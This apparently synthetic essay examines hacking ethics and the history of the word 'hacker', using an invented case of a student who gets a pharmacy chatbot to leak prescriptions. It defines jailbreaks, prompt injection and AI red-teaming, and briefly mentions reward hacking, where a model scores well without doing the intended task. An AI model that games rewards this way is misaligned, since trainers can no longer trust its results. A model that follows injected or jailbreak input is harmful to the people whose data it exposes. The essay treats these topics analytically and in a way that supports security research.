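# Hacking as exploration and hacking as crime: the hacker ethic, intent, and the testing of AI systems

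## What is in dispute, and the terms it needs

Hacking has two common meanings. In the exploratory sense, it means finding out how a system works and making it do things its makers did not plan. In the intrusion sense, it means getting into a computer system, or part of one, without permission. Raicu, in *Unavoidable Ethical Questions About… Hacking*, starts from an exploratory definition, in which hackers modify hardware and software for "a goal outside of the creator's original purpose". *Explore Terms*, the glossary of the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, uses the intrusion sense and defines a hacker as an unauthorised user who gains or tries to gain access to an information system.

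The hacker ethic, a set of values that the journalist Steven Levy described in 1984, favours unlimited access to computers and free information. People who defend hacking in this spirit argue that exploring a system is neutral in itself and that the explorer's intent decides whether it is wrong. Critics reply that the system owner's permission matters whatever the explorer intended. The same argument now extends to AI models, which anyone can prompt in plain language and which sometimes produce output that nobody planned.

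A good deal of the quarrel comes from running separate questions together. A small invented case helps to pull them apart.

### The student and the pharmacy's chatbot

An online pharmacy's public website has a chatbot that answers questions about deliveries. A student asks where her parcel is but mistypes one digit of her order number. The chatbot replies with another customer's name, street address and prescription.

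The student has found a vulnerability. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, defines a vulnerability on its *Vulnerability* page as a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a security policy, "explicit or implicit". Finding one takes neither skill nor malice. Several definitions in the *vulnerability* entry of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary cover weaknesses that a person may exploit on purpose or trigger by accident. An exploit is a technique for using a vulnerability to get past a system's security. When the student makes her typing error, she has no exploit. If she types a second wrong number because she has seen what the first one did, she is using an exploit, even though the keystrokes look the same.

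So far there is little to blame her for. What happens when the facts change, one at a time?

**Permission.** If the pharmacy had hired her to look for this sort of thing, she would be carrying out a penetration test, in which assessors search for vulnerabilities and try to get round a system's security features with its owner's agreement. A red team is a group with permission to imitate a likely adversary's attack on an organisation. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* notes the paradox that such people "gain unauthorized access to computers with authorization".

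The joke works because authorisation has two layers. NIST's *authorization* entry has one definition about a right or permission to use a resource and another about the access privileges of a user or a program, which is closer to what the machine's settings allow. A hired tester has the company's permission, but the settings are meant to keep her out. The student is in the opposite position, because the chatbot gave her the record although nobody at the pharmacy had decided that she could have it. The first layer is the one that matters for blame, so authorisation here means permission from whoever controls a system to use it, or a part of it, in a given way.

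It is hard to say whether she lacked that permission. CISA defines unauthorised access as access that violates the *stated* security policy, so hers might not count if the pharmacy never wrote down a rule about order numbers. CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability also covers implicit policies, and a pharmacy obviously does not want strangers reading prescriptions. The legal scholar Orin Kerr proposes a clearer test in *Norms of Computer Trespass*. Access is unauthorised when the owner requires authentication (proof of who the user is, such as a password) and the person who gets in is neither the authenticated user nor that user's agent. If the chatbot asks for no login, the student's access is authorised under this test, even when she reads a tenth stranger's order. If the pharmacy normally keeps orders behind a password and the chatbot let her get round it, her access may well be unauthorised.

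Kerr offers the test as a stopgap for judges. He argues in *Norms of Computer Trespass* that authorisation depends on shared understandings of trespass, which are still unsettled online. He thinks this is why US courts have split over statutes such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against computer intrusion.

**Aim.** Now suppose she has no permission and goes on to read ten more orders. Intent is what a person aims to do, and motive is the reason for doing it. Her intent is to read ten strangers' orders, whether her motive is to show the pharmacy how bad the leak is, to satisfy her curiosity, or to earn money from a friend who buys addresses. People who say "she had good intentions" usually mean her motive, and this usage causes trouble later in the argument.

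The popular hat colours mix motive with permission. A white hat hacks legally, normally with the owner's consent. A black hat breaks the law for gain or out of malice. In the most common usage, a grey hat acts without permission but also without malice. *Invitation to Cybersecurity* instead uses the label for people who do both legal and illegal hacking. The student with the ten orders, who wanted to help, is a grey hat in the first sense.

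CISA's glossary is less clear about how to classify her. It defines a hacker only by lack of authorisation, while the longer of its two definitions of "attacker" requires malicious intent, so she could be a hacker without being an attacker. But the shorter definition covers anyone who carries out an attack, and an attack includes any attempt to gain unauthorised access, so under that definition she is an attacker too.

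She wonders whether the chatbot can also change a delivery address, and tries it on a stranger's order. She knows that someone's medicine might go astray, though she does not want it to. Recklessness is going ahead while aware of a serious risk of harm that one does not aim at. It is a reason to blame her that does not depend on her wanting something bad.

**Harm.** The parcel may go to the wrong house, leaving a patient without tablets for a week, or the pharmacy's staff may notice the odd address and correct it the same afternoon. The harm differs, although the student's act, aim and knowledge are the same in both cases.

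*Experimental Measurement of Attitudes Regarding Cybercrime* (Graves, Acquisti and Anderson, 2014) reports six survey experiments, built much like this example, that measured how people react to such changes. US residents read about an invented man, Tom Smith, who finds a flaw in an insurance company's website, uses it to enter the internal network and downloads 100,000 customer records, which he neither uses nor releases. Each experiment varied one feature of the story. In the one on motivation, some participants read that Smith wanted money, others that he was a student teaching himself security, and others that he was an activist hoping to expose corporate corruption. Participants rated how wrongful, harmful and serious his actions were on seven-point scales, and chose a punishment from eleven options ranging from none to life in prison.

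Participants thought break-ins by activists were significantly less blameworthy than break-ins for profit, and wanted significantly lighter sentences for them. The number of records, which ranged from ten to a million, affected how serious the crime seemed, and participants recommended harsher punishment when the break-in cost more money. The researchers had suspected that consequences might outweigh everything else, so they kept harm to a minimum in most versions of the story.

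The researchers recruited people through an online marketplace for small jobs and asked their opinions about a made-up case, in which Smith went much further than the student did. They also asked how serious "the crime Tom Smith committed" was, which assumes that his actions were a crime, the very point in dispute about the student.

**What she did with the finding.** She could post it on social media that night, sell it, or keep quiet. Coordinated disclosure means telling the company or an intermediary privately and allowing time for a repair before anyone publishes the details. Many companies set rules for this in a vulnerability disclosure policy. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes these policies as rules of engagement for outside testers.

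They also quote the US Department of Justice's 2022 definition of good-faith security research. Under this definition, the researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, must work in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use what she learns primarily to promote security. The student's first slip does not qualify because she was not testing anything. Her ten later look-ups might, but it is questionable whether they were designed to avoid harm, since she could have asked a friend to place an order and looked that up instead.

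### What the chatbot adds

Because the flaw was discovered in conversation with an AI system, people may use newer terms, some of which fit badly.

Model probing means sending a model chosen inputs to learn what it can do, what it refuses and what it reveals. The nearest term in NIST (2025), a guide to attacks on machine-learning systems, is "query access", the ability to send a model queries and receive its outputs. NIST defines this as an attacker's capability, though every customer of the pharmacy also has it.

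A jailbreak is an input with which a user tries to get around the restrictions on a model's outputs, such as its refusals. NIST's definition includes this purpose, so under it nobody can jailbreak a model by accident. Prompt injection is input that makes a model depart from its designer's instructions. It is possible because applications combine text from untrusted sources with the designer's own. The injection is direct if the user types it, and indirect if someone has hidden it in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email.

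The student did neither. The chatbot prompts users for an order number, and it may have followed its instructions exactly. Its designers forgot to make it check who was asking. This kind of mistake predates chatbots, and the best match in NIST's list is "privacy compromise", which means unauthorised access to restricted information in an AI system, including sensitive data that the model can reach. The definition depends on whether the access was authorised and does not require malice.

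The term "AI red-teaming" causes more confusion than any of these. NIST defines it as structured testing, often by adversarial methods, to find flaws in an AI system, including undesirable behaviour and risks of misuse. This definition leaves out permission, which is part of CISA's definition of a red team. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), by contrast, describes the work as typically done in controlled settings with the developer's collaboration, though it also reports that the field has no consensus on its scope or structure. Longpre and colleagues apply the term to outsiders who test released systems, with or without explicit consent. So the student could truthfully say, in one sense of the term, that she was red-teaming the pharmacy's chatbot, and a security manager could think she was claiming permission she never had.

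The customs around such testing are also unsettled. Longpre et al. draw on informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues, and report widely differing impressions of which forms of red-teaming are acceptable and whether, and when, a tester should notify a company before publishing. These discussions are weak evidence about the field as a whole, though the participants do this kind of work.

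### The same facts and different verdicts

In one version of the case, every fact is settled. The student mistypes her number and sees a stranger's prescription. She tries two more numbers to find out whether it was a fluke, reads two more prescriptions, and stops. That evening she writes to the pharmacy and tells nobody else. She had no permission, the pharmacy fixes the flaw within the week, and the only harm to customers is a small loss of privacy.

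The pharmacy's lawyer says she hacked it, because after the first reply she knew the records were not hers and she went back for more. A friend who writes software says she didn't, because she typed order numbers into a public box meant for them. Her lecturer says she did, and means it as a compliment. The lawyer and the lecturer both call it hacking but mean different things by the word. The lawyer and the friend both use it to mean intrusion, but they disagree about what it takes to withhold permission. More detail about that evening would not settle either disagreement.

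Whether she did wrong is a separate question from what to call her act, and the answers to the two do not always match. The friend may deny that she hacked anything and still think it shabby to read a third person's prescription, like reading on in a letter after noticing that it is addressed to a neighbour. The lawyer may insist on "intrusion" and still thank her for the email. Raicu notes that what some hackers describe as sharing, others call stealing.

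Survey evidence supports this distinction between calling an act unauthorised and condemning it. In *Measuring Computer Use Norms*, Kugler asked ordinary people which uses of a computer they thought were authorised and how much punishment each deserved. Their views on authorisation strongly predicted their views on punishment, but many people judged common kinds of misuse to be unauthorised yet undeserving of any meaningful punishment. Majorities considered it unauthorised to ignore a website's terms of service, read the news at work, or connect to a neighbour's open wireless network. A person can think an act wrong without wanting the state to punish it. Still, Kugler considers the divergence a problem for laws that treat computer misuse as a kind of trespass, and it is equally a problem for anyone who thinks that showing an act was unauthorised is enough to show it was wrong.

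### Four claims

The defence of hacking as neutral exploration consists of four claims. "Neutral" means neither right nor wrong in itself, apart from any aims or effects.

1. Knowledge of a flaw is neutral.
2. The act of finding a flaw is neutral.
3. Entering a system without permission is neutral.
4. Intent settles blame.

The first claim is the easiest to accept. If the student mentions the leak to her sister over dinner, the sister now knows about it but has done nothing. However, "knowledge of a flaw" can mean two things. NIST's *technical vulnerability information* entry has one definition that covers the flaw and another that covers a detailed description of it, including the steps or code needed to exploit it. The claim is easier to accept for someone who only knows that the pharmacy leaks orders than for someone who has working instructions for collecting them.

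Finding something out is an act, so it can wrong people in a way that merely knowing it cannot. The student could learn the same fact about the chatbot from a consenting friend's order or from three strangers' prescriptions. If using the prescriptions wrongs the strangers, the second claim is false in that case, but this does not affect the first claim.

The third claim goes further still. A researcher can often find a flaw without entering anyone else's system, for example by studying a copy of a program on her own computer. Finding and entering are harder to separate when a service runs on a company's machines, because the surest way to learn whether the chatbot will reveal a private record is to get it to reveal one. This makes it easy to mistake arguments that support only the first claim for arguments that support the third. For example, the fact that knowing about the leak is harmless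 does not show that the student was entitled to look at the third prescription.

The fourth claim is about the person, while the others are about knowledge and acts. It does not follow from the third, and it could be true even if the third is false. Someone who thinks that every entry without permission is wrong may still hold that a well-meaning student deserves no blame for it. And accepting that entry is neutral does not settle whether to blame the student who redirected a stranger's medicine to see whether she could, without aiming at the harm she risked. The fourth claim also depends on what "intent" means. A student who reads ten orders to warn the pharmacy and one who reads them to sell the addresses both intend to read ten orders, so intent distinguishes them only if it includes what each wanted the orders for.

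## How the word hacking came to have two meanings

The pharmacy's lawyer and the student's lecturer both said she had hacked the chatbot, but the lawyer meant it as an accusation and the lecturer as praise. Programmers who use the word as praise often add that this is its original meaning and that journalists spoiled it in the 1980s. In the earliest surviving texts the word does have an innocent meaning, but by 1963 a student newspaper was using it for people who charged their phone calls to someone else, twenty years before the national press took it up.

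### Trains and telephones

The Tech Model Railroad Club was a student society at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with a large train layout and a complicated electrical system to run it. The club's minutes for 5 April 1955 record that a Mr Eccles wanted "anyone working or hacking on the electrical system" to turn the power off first to avoid blowing a fuse. *hack (verb) / hacker* (2020), an entry on a word-history website, takes the line from a 2002 history of the club and infers that members thought of hacking as more playful and experimental than working. The word "or" is weak evidence for that inference, but the minutes do show people using "hacking" for fiddling with a technical system. No computer was involved, and the only risk mentioned was a blown fuse.

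Nobody knows exactly how they came by the word. The verb had meant chopping since the Middle Ages, and the same entry records an American using the noun for an attempt in 1830. Ben Zimmer, a language columnist interviewed by WGBH (2017), sees a second ancestor in "hackney", an ordinary horse for hire, which also gave English the hack writer. In *Origin of the word "hacker" in computers* (1985), a letter to the computer magazine BYTE, W. D. Maurer remembered something similar. He wrote that at MIT in 1965, the programmer Richard Greenblatt and his friends loved programs that took very little time to write, and called the inelegant results hacks. Maurer believed he was there when people first applied the word to programming. But he was writing twenty years later, and he had arrived at MIT ten years after Mr Eccles made his request.

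The club also left a dictionary, and Peter Samson wrote its first edition in June 1959. It has four definitions of "hack": a thing done to no useful purpose, a project that somebody has unwisely talked himself into, "an entropy booster" (something that adds to the disorder of the world), and, as a verb, to produce a hack. A hacker is "one who hacks, or makes them". In notes he added in 2005, Samson explained that he had understood a hack as an unorthodox use of technology, which engineers typically frowned on. He wrote that the word implied neither malice nor benevolence. One of his examples of a good hack was using a room-sized computer to play music.

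Samson wrote his notes from memory 46 years later, when people had been arguing over the word for two decades. The definitions are better evidence, but they are jokes. In *The TMRC Dictionary*, his introduction to the annotated text, Samson explains that he intended the whole dictionary to be humorous and that the club thought every entry funny. Readers can safely conclude that members used "hack" for pointless or ill-advised projects and were fond of them, but it would be rash to infer a considered view about anyone's ethics.

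The third text describes hackers less fondly. It is a front-page story by Henry Lichstein, headlined "Telephone Hackers Active", in the 20 November 1963 issue of MIT's student newspaper, *The Tech*. Professor Carlton Tucker, who ran the institute's phone system, blamed "so-called hackers" for cuts in the service. They had tied up all the tie-lines (direct phone lines) between MIT and Harvard, and had charged long-distance calls to a local radar installation. One method was to connect the PDP-1, an early computer, to the phone system and have it search the lines for an outside dial tone.

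The newspaper called all of these acts hacking, though they were rather different. The tie-lines had been open to general use until MIT altered most of its phones to block them, so the students who clogged them were abusing something they had permission to use. Charging calls to a radar station looks more like theft. Getting a computer to hunt for a dial tone, apart from the purpose it served, is the sort of thing Samson might have put in his dictionary.

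### Which sense came first?

Fred Shapiro, a law librarian at Yale who edits a dictionary of quotations, posted the 1963 article to the American Dialect Society's mailing list in 2003. He used it to argue that the sinister meaning was at least as old as the benign one. If the first people on record as "hackers" were running up other people's phone bills, the belief that the word had started with a good meaning and later acquired a bad one seemed to be wishful thinking.

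The 1959 dictionary led Shapiro to abandon the argument. O'Toole (2010), in *hacker (antedating Tech Model Railroad Club of MIT)*, sent the same mailing list Samson's definitions from an online copy and warned that somebody should check them on paper. Jesse Sheidlower, an editor at the *Oxford English Dictionary* (OED), confirmed the wording from photocopies of the 1959 and 1960 editions. Shapiro explains why he changed his mind in a magazine column, *The birth of the hacker*, which credits Sheidlower with the discovery. He also told the mailing list that he had changed his mind in Shapiro (2025), *Antedating of "Hacking" and "Hack"*, but there he credited O'Toole.

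In the 2025 message he still maintained that the 1963 article is a very early example of "hacking" in the sense of unauthorised access to computers, for which the OED's first example dated from 1983. Morris (2025), replying in the same thread, disagreed because the students had used a computer to do something to the phone lines, rather than breaking into a computer. Morris seems to be right. But if early examples must involve computers, the 1959 definitions are not early examples of "hacker" in the sense of a keen programmer, since, as O'Toole had pointed out in 2010, they do not mention computers either. The OED of 1989 dated that sense to 1976.

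A harmless use of the word appears in 1955, harmless definitions in 1959 and the first known complaint in 1963. How people used it in conversation is less clear, because only three short pieces of writing survive, all from one campus, and students who were tampering with the phones in 1959 had good reason to keep it out of the minutes. Tucker called the hackers "so-called", which suggests that the name was in use before the newspaper printed it, but doesn't show who chose it or whether they were proud of it. Older examples may turn up. Later editions of a well-known list of programmers' slang mention, without giving a source, a report that teenage radio hams used the word in the mid-1950s.

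Both meanings then remained in use for years. Shapiro found mentions of vending-machine hacking in *The Tech* in 1972, fire-alarm hacking in 1973 and elevator hacking in 1974. He was an undergraduate at MIT and remembers the malicious meaning as widespread in the early 1970s. In Stewart Brand's December 1972 *Rolling Stone* article about people who programmed computers for fun, somebody calls "hacker" "a term of derision and also the ultimate compliment".

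It is also unclear what proving which meaning came first would settle. Many But Finite's *First Recorded Usage of "Hacker"*, a programmer's blog post about the 1963 article, gives the example of "computer", which once meant a person who did calculations for a living. Nobody thinks it is a mistake to use the word for a machine.

### The hackers' own dictionary

By 1983 programmers had written down both meanings themselves. *The Hacker's Dictionary*, by Steele, Woods and colleagues, revised the Jargon File, a slang list that people at Stanford, MIT and other computer laboratories had been compiling since 1975. Its entry for "hacker" has seven senses. The first is someone who likes finding out exactly how computers work and "how to stretch their capabilities". The next five cover enthusiasts, fast programmers and experts of various kinds. The seventh is "a malicious or inquisitive meddler who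 tries to discover information by poking around".

Under the seventh sense, a "password hacker" tries to discover other people's passwords, possibly by deceptive or illegal means. A "network hacker" tries to learn about a computer network, perhaps to improve it and perhaps to interfere with it, and "one can tell the difference only by context and tone of voice". So in 1983 some of the best-known hackers in the United States used the same word for curious and malicious meddlers, and admitted that an outsider would struggle to tell them apart.

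They were relaxed about trespass, too. One sense of "hack" in the book is a brilliant practical joke, whose value depends on its cleverness, harmlessness, surprise, fame and "appropriate use of technology", with no mention of permission. In the first example, from 1961, students from the California Institute of Technology sabotaged the University of Washington's display at the Rose Bowl football game, where spectators held up coloured cards to form pictures. The students picked a lock to steal an instruction sheet, picked it again the next day to take the master plans, and broke in a third time to leave altered versions. The crowd spelled out CALTECH. Steele and colleagues call this a classic hack. Their other example is a balloon that MIT students buried under the field at Harvard's stadium in 1982, after eight expeditions in the small hours. It burst during the game against Yale, with a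 note attached saying it was not dangerous.

Steele's account of his own youth is similar. As a teenager he was one of the "unauthorized but tolerated" visitors at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Greenblatt once threw him out for monopolising the only terminal that printed good-quality letters. Steele admits that he deserved it, and says he was back within a week or two. He was thrown out for being a nuisance rather than for being there without permission, which everyone already knew about.

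This light-hearted book by insiders naturally dwells on pranks that ended well. Even so, it makes it hard to believe that exploratory hacking was once purely lawful and that outsiders later confused it with breaking in.

### 1983 in the news

In *Word Watch*, a radio feature on the word, Goldman traces the public change to a few months of that year. *WarGames*, a film about a teenager who connects to a military supercomputer and sets off a nuclear panic, came out first. Goldman says nobody in the film uses the word "hacker". Two months after its release, the FBI raided the 414s, a group of teenagers named after Milwaukee's telephone area code. They had got into several prominent computer systems, including one at the nuclear weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, which said they had reached no classified information. Reporters immediately compared them with the film. In September the group's seventeen-year-old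 spokesman, Neal Patrick, testified before Congress. Dan Glickman, the congressman chairing the hearing, opened it by showing about four minutes of *WarGames*, which he thought outlined the problem "fairly clearly".

Most Americans were learning what a hacker was from these stories, but a few came across a more favorable meaning. Zimmer points to Steven Levy's book *Hackers*, the source of the hacker ethic, which used the word in a generally positive way. For *Can Our Kids Hack It With Computers?*, Alper (2014) read 74 issues of American computer magazines for children and families from 1983 to 1987 and found frequent, often approving talk of hackers. But one of these magazines, *K-Power*, complained in its first issue, in February 1984, that people misused "hacker", and ran a contest called "Name That Hacker" to find a replacement. One nineteen-year-old from Kentucky sent in "HACKERS OR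 ELSE!!!", saying he was still proud of the name.

### Why "cracker" failed

Richard Stallman, a programmer at MIT and a co-author of *The Hacker's Dictionary*, made a better-known suggestion in 1984, which was to call people who break security "crackers" and keep "hacker" for the explorers. Later editors of the Jargon File agreed with him. In their entry for *hacker*, they marked the intrusion sense "deprecated" and added that "cracker" was the correct term. They also changed the "malicious or inquisitive meddler" of 1983 to a simply malicious one, and the information he tried to discover to "sensitive information". WGBH quotes the revised text as if it dated from 1975, which makes the word's early meaning look purer than it was.

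The same entry borrows a definition from RFC 1392, a glossary for internet users that network engineers published in 1993. The glossary defines a hacker as someone who "delights in having an intimate understanding of the internal workings of a system". It has a separate entry for "cracker", so the two words were fully separate in written definitions ten years after *WarGames*.

Hardly anyone outside programming adopted the word "cracker". Zimmer says that it "didn't really work". One reason is that intruders already called themselves hackers and had no wish to stop. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning discovered this when she talked to nine of them, aged 17 to 28, for her 1990 paper *Concerning Hackers Who Break into Computer Systems*. She conceded that Stallman's term might be more accurate, but kept "hacker" because her subjects used it for themselves and were all interested in learning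 about systems. They fitted both the first and the last of the 1983 definitions. One told her that hacking meant making systems "do what they were never intended to do", and that breaking in was only a small part of it. Years later, a writer in *Phrack*, a magazine for intruders, still insisted that only people who gain unauthorised access deserve the name, and that taking electronics apart to see how they work does not count. Many But Finite quotes him and adds that "cracker" was also a difficult choice because it already had a popular meaning, a person who strips the copy protection from software.

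Hackers also disagreed among themselves about what the word meant, so reporters had no single usage to follow. The anthropologist Gabriella Coleman told Goldman that some security specialists deny that people who write free software are hackers, because they are only building and tinkering. Some free-software programmers reply that hacking is always constructive and that anyone who transgresses is not a hacker.

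These are observers' explanations, and nobody seems to have tested them. The word "cracker" was also ambiguous, which would have caused trouble even if every newspaper had adopted it. By Zimmer's account, crackers are people who break into computer systems, but Coleman describes the term as one for people who do so maliciously, or who destroy or steal. Someone who breaks in out of curiosity and takes nothing is a cracker by Zimmer's definition but not by Coleman's, and this was exactly the kind of person people were quarrelling over. The later Jargon File has no obvious place for such a person, because its editors had deleted "inquisitive".

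### Moving the judgement into an adjective

Programmers could instead call everybody a "hacker" and put another word in front of it. An "ethical hacker" is much the same as a white hat, someone who breaks into a system with the owner's agreement. "Hacker" then describes a skill, and the adjective or the colour of the hat expresses approval or blame. Unlike "cracker", these terms make sense even to someone who has only heard "hacker" used for criminals.

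The drawback of this solution is that it accepts the negative meaning of "hacker" that Stallman opposed. People say "ethical hacker" because they expect listeners to assume that an ordinary hacker has bad intentions.

The adjective "ethical" can also mislead, because it sounds like a judgement of character but usually means that the hacker has an agreement with the system's owner. A bored consultant who tests the pharmacy's chatbot for a day rate is an ethical hacker. The student who read ten strangers' orders because she wanted to warn the company is a grey hat at best, although her motive may be more admirable than the consultant's. "Authorised hacker" would be a clearer term for the consultant.

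### Did the label change policy?

Scholars have argued that the new image of the hacker shaped American law. Publicity about hackers did play some part. Glickman showed the film at his hearing, and in *Computer Crime*, Congress's own research agency, the Office of Technology Assessment (1986), judged that "some of the motivation" for finally passing the CFAA in 1984 seemed to come from media attention to hackers. The timing is consistent with this. Bills on computer crime had failed in earlier Congresses, beginning with one from Senator Abraham Ribicoff in 1977, but the Congress that sat in 1983 and 1984 considered at least ten measures and passed the CFAA in its final hours.

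But the office thought the main cause was a growing belief, dating from the 1970s, that existing laws on fraud, theft and trespass did not cover some computer abuses or were too weak to deter them. States were legislating too, and by late 1985, 45 of them had computer crime laws. Something like the CFAA might well have passed without *WarGames*, though perhaps later.

Officials did not simply accept the image. Glickman's own House Subcommittee on Transportation, Aviation and Materials reported in *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (April 1984) that the media "consistently" focused on hackers and other outsiders, while the greatest threat came from people with authorised access. It recommended stricter clearance for federal workers who handled sensitive data. The Office of Technology Assessment also thought that the significance of teenage hackers "has been overblown". It found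 that many of their break-ins had done little damage or could have been prevented by simple safeguards such as better passwords.

Alper reports a 2008 study by Stephanie Schulte that goes much further, holding that *WarGames* largely provided both the impetus and the framework for the hearings that led to the CFAA. The film clip and the timing support "impetus" up to a point, but "framework" is harder to establish. The 1984 act focused on trespass, meaning unauthorised access to certain kinds of information, while several rival bills focused on fraud and damage. A focus on trespass fits a story about an outsider dialling in, but lawmakers who had never seen the film could have chosen the same approach.

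Alper also draws on two works that are more about meaning than legislation. She cites Debora Halbert's 1997 article, among others, for the view that a moral panic gave all hackers a bad name, including those who thought of themselves as benevolent. Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 article describes a transformation of hackers "from heroes to hooligans". Nissenbaum holds that the meaning of the terms changed, not just people's opinion of a fixed group. If she is right, someone who says "hackers are criminals" may be stating what the word now means to him, and pointing to a law-abiding hacker won't persuade him, because he will say that person isn't a hacker. Her claim is a plausible reading of how people talk, but it does not show that any vote in Congress or court sentence would have gone differently under another name. Showing that would require comparing similar break-ins that the press described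 in different words.

*Paul Taylor's Forthcoming "Hacker" Book* (Taylor, 1997) draws on interviews with hackers, academics and members of the computer security industry between 1989 and 1993. Taylor argues that the industry built its professional identity partly by casting hackers as outsiders. One interviewee, with 36 years in the business, wanted no contact with hackers "under any circumstances". He had met very few and appeared to base his idea of them on the most publicised criminal cases. Professor Herschberg of Delft told Taylor that moral outrage also let system owners avoid blame for their own poor security.

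The interviews are good evidence that the hostility existed and that some of it was second-hand. Taylor's account of the purpose it served is interpretation. Several of the people he quotes had spent their time cleaning up after break-ins, which could explain their resentment without any appeal to professional identity.

### Hackers in security work and in the press

Dictionaries now accept both meanings. The American Heritage Dictionary's entry for *hacker* lists the proficient programmer and the illegal intruder as parts (a) and (b) of a single numbered sense, with neither marked as a mistake.

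In security work, the meaning of "hacker" depends on who is using the word. A company that advertises for ethical hackers wants people who can break into systems but will do so only when asked. In a government glossary such as CISA's, a hacker is an unauthorised user, someone to keep out. The same person may fit both descriptions at different times. Coleman notes in *Hackers* that many people who learned to break into systems illegally have since become respected security researchers, and that the skills carry over easily because the first step in closing a way in is finding it.

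News reports mostly use the word in the intrusion sense, and use it loosely. Goldman objects to three examples that he says were not hacks: a British tabloid got into a missing girl's voicemail, activists knocked websites offline by flooding them with traffic, and a student guessed his way into the politician Sarah Palin's email. His complaint mixes the two senses of the word. Guessing a password takes no ingenuity, so it isn't hacking in the exploratory sense, but it is in the intrusion sense, which requires only getting in without permission. Flooding a website is hacking in neither sense, since the attackers never get in and most of those Goldman had in mind were running a ready-made program.

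Outside crime stories, the approving sense is widely used. Companies and governments hold hackathons, in which programmers build something in a day or two, and Facebook put a large "Hack" sign at its headquarters. The journalist Danny O'Brien coined "life hacks" in 2004 for the small systems that productive programmers use to organise themselves, and felt slightly guilty when people began to write about hacking their shoelaces. Both senses are now also used in AI. OpenAI has accused the *New York Times* of paying someone to hack ChatGPT, and researchers speak of "reward hacking" when a model finds a way to score well without doing the task its trainers intended.

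## Is discovering what a system can do morally neutral?

The programmers who wanted to keep "hacker" for explorers also had a moral case for exploring, which Levy (1984) put into words in *Hackers: Heroes of the Computer Revolution*. His account of the dozen or so people who gathered around the TX-0, an early MIT computer, in the late 1950s lists six principles. Access to computers, and to anything that might teach people how the world works, "should be unlimited and total". All information should be free. Hackers should mistrust authority and promote decentralisation. They should judge each other by their hacking and ignore degrees, age, race and position. The last two are that people can create art and beauty on a computer, and that computers can change lives for the better.

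Nobody in the group had written this down. Levy says they silently agreed on it, and he put it into words about 25 years later.

The demand for free information is narrower than it sounds. Levy was thinking mainly of programs, which people around the TX-0 kept in a drawer so that others wouldn't have to write them again. Denning points out that the computers were research machines. When she asked Stallman what he meant by free information, he limited it to "generally useful" information and excluded confidential facts about individuals.

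The demand for access was much broader. Levy writes that hackers resented any person, physical barrier or law that stopped them from taking things apart, and thought anyone annoyed enough by a traffic light should be welcome to open its control box and improve it. When the railroad club needed relays, a few members waited until dark and took them from wherever the parts were kept. They called this the Midnight Requisitioning Committee. Levy says none of them seemed to think of it as stealing, and calls this "a willful blindness".

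### The plea of curiosity

*The Conscience of a Hacker* (The Mentor, 1986) makes a more personal case. The Mentor wrote it on 8 January 1986, shortly after his arrest, and *Phrack* published it. *1980s Hacker Manifesto* (Schneier, 2026) gives his real name as Loyd Blankenship. Much of the short text is about school, where teachers suspect a clever, bored pupil of copying. The pupil discovers a computer that does what he wants, and then an online message board where he feels at home. The Mentor writes, "My crime is that of curiosity," and adds that he is also guilty of judging people by what they say and think, and of outsmarting his accusers.

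This defence is patchy. He admits to using a service without paying for it, arguing that it would be cheap if profiteers didn't run it, which is a complaint about prices. He says that his accusers build atomic bombs and wage wars, but that has no bearing on whether he may enter someone's computer. He never claims to have done no damage. The manifesto explains very well why a bored teenager would want to explore, but a reader could believe all of it and still think he should have stayed out.

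### What Denning's hackers told her

In late 1989, the editor of a hacker magazine, who called himself Frank Drake, asked to interview Denning, a computer security researcher. She agreed, hoping to discourage break-ins. His questions about privacy surprised her and made her curious enough to seek out the nine hackers in her 1990 paper.

Some hackers said they broke into computer systems to learn. One student was bored by his high school's programming courses, which were all elementary. Another hacker compared himself to someone engrossed in finding new ways to get information out of a library.

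All of them said that malicious hacking was wrong, and they worried about accidental damage too. One wrote that he never deleted a file, and that one of the first things he did on a new system was to disable the command for deleting them. (If he disabled it for everybody, he was altering the system in order to avoid altering it.)

They also accepted that some things should stay private, and thought it wrong to break into hospital systems, read confidential information about individuals or steal classified information. They wanted the workings of security technology, such as the design of a government encryption standard, to be public, but not the secrets it protected. But they did not think it wrong to break into many other systems, use idle computer time and download system files in order to learn.

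Denning warned that she did not "claim to have conducted a scientific study". Her subjects were people willing to talk to a security researcher about their own conduct, and she thanks Stallman in her acknowledgements for putting her in contact with hackers. Her abstract says her initial findings suggest that hackers want to help and often have very high standards, which is a stronger claim than this sample supports. The conversations are good evidence of what some hackers believed in 1990, but not of how hackers in general behaved.

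Even these hackers had reasons besides learning. One described "the illicit thrill of doing something illegal". Denning also quotes Eric Corley, who spent hours pressing telephone buttons to list the active mailboxes on a voicemail system. He wanted to be the first to have a list he was not supposed to have, rather than to get a mailbox.

Denning later changed her mind. After interviewing people in law enforcement and industry who investigated intrusions, she concluded in *Postscript to "Concerning Hackers Who Break into Computer Systems"* (Denning, 1995) that the evidence did not support many of the hackers' claims. She no longer recommended working closely with hackers, and doubted that many of them wanted anyone to stop their attacks, because that would spoil the game. She had earlier been an expert witness for the defence of Craig Neidorf, the student who published *Phrack*, after the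 US government indicted him on ten felony counts. In 1995, however, she used an issue of *Phrack*, with its articles on cracking passwords and erasing one's tracks, as an example of the harm hackers did.

Neither the paper nor its postscript is a scientific study. Denning listened first to hackers and then to the people who pursued them, and she didn't collect quantitative data from either group. But her later sources, unlike most of the hackers, knew what an intrusion was like for the people running the system.

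### The argument in steps

In the encyclopedia entry *Hacker Ethics*, the philosopher Deborah Johnson quotes a short statement of the hackers' position from the later Jargon File, which holds that breaking into systems for fun and exploration is acceptable as long as the person commits "no theft, vandalism, or breach of confidentiality". Together with Levy's principles and the views of Denning's hackers, this position forms an argument with four premises and a conclusion.

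1. Understanding how systems work is valuable.
2. Some of this understanding comes only from trying things out on a system.
3. A careful explorer damages nothing, takes nothing that anyone will miss and leaves private information alone.
4. Someone who does no damage, takes nothing and invades nobody's privacy wrongs nobody.
5. So careful exploration is not wrong, whoever the system belongs to.

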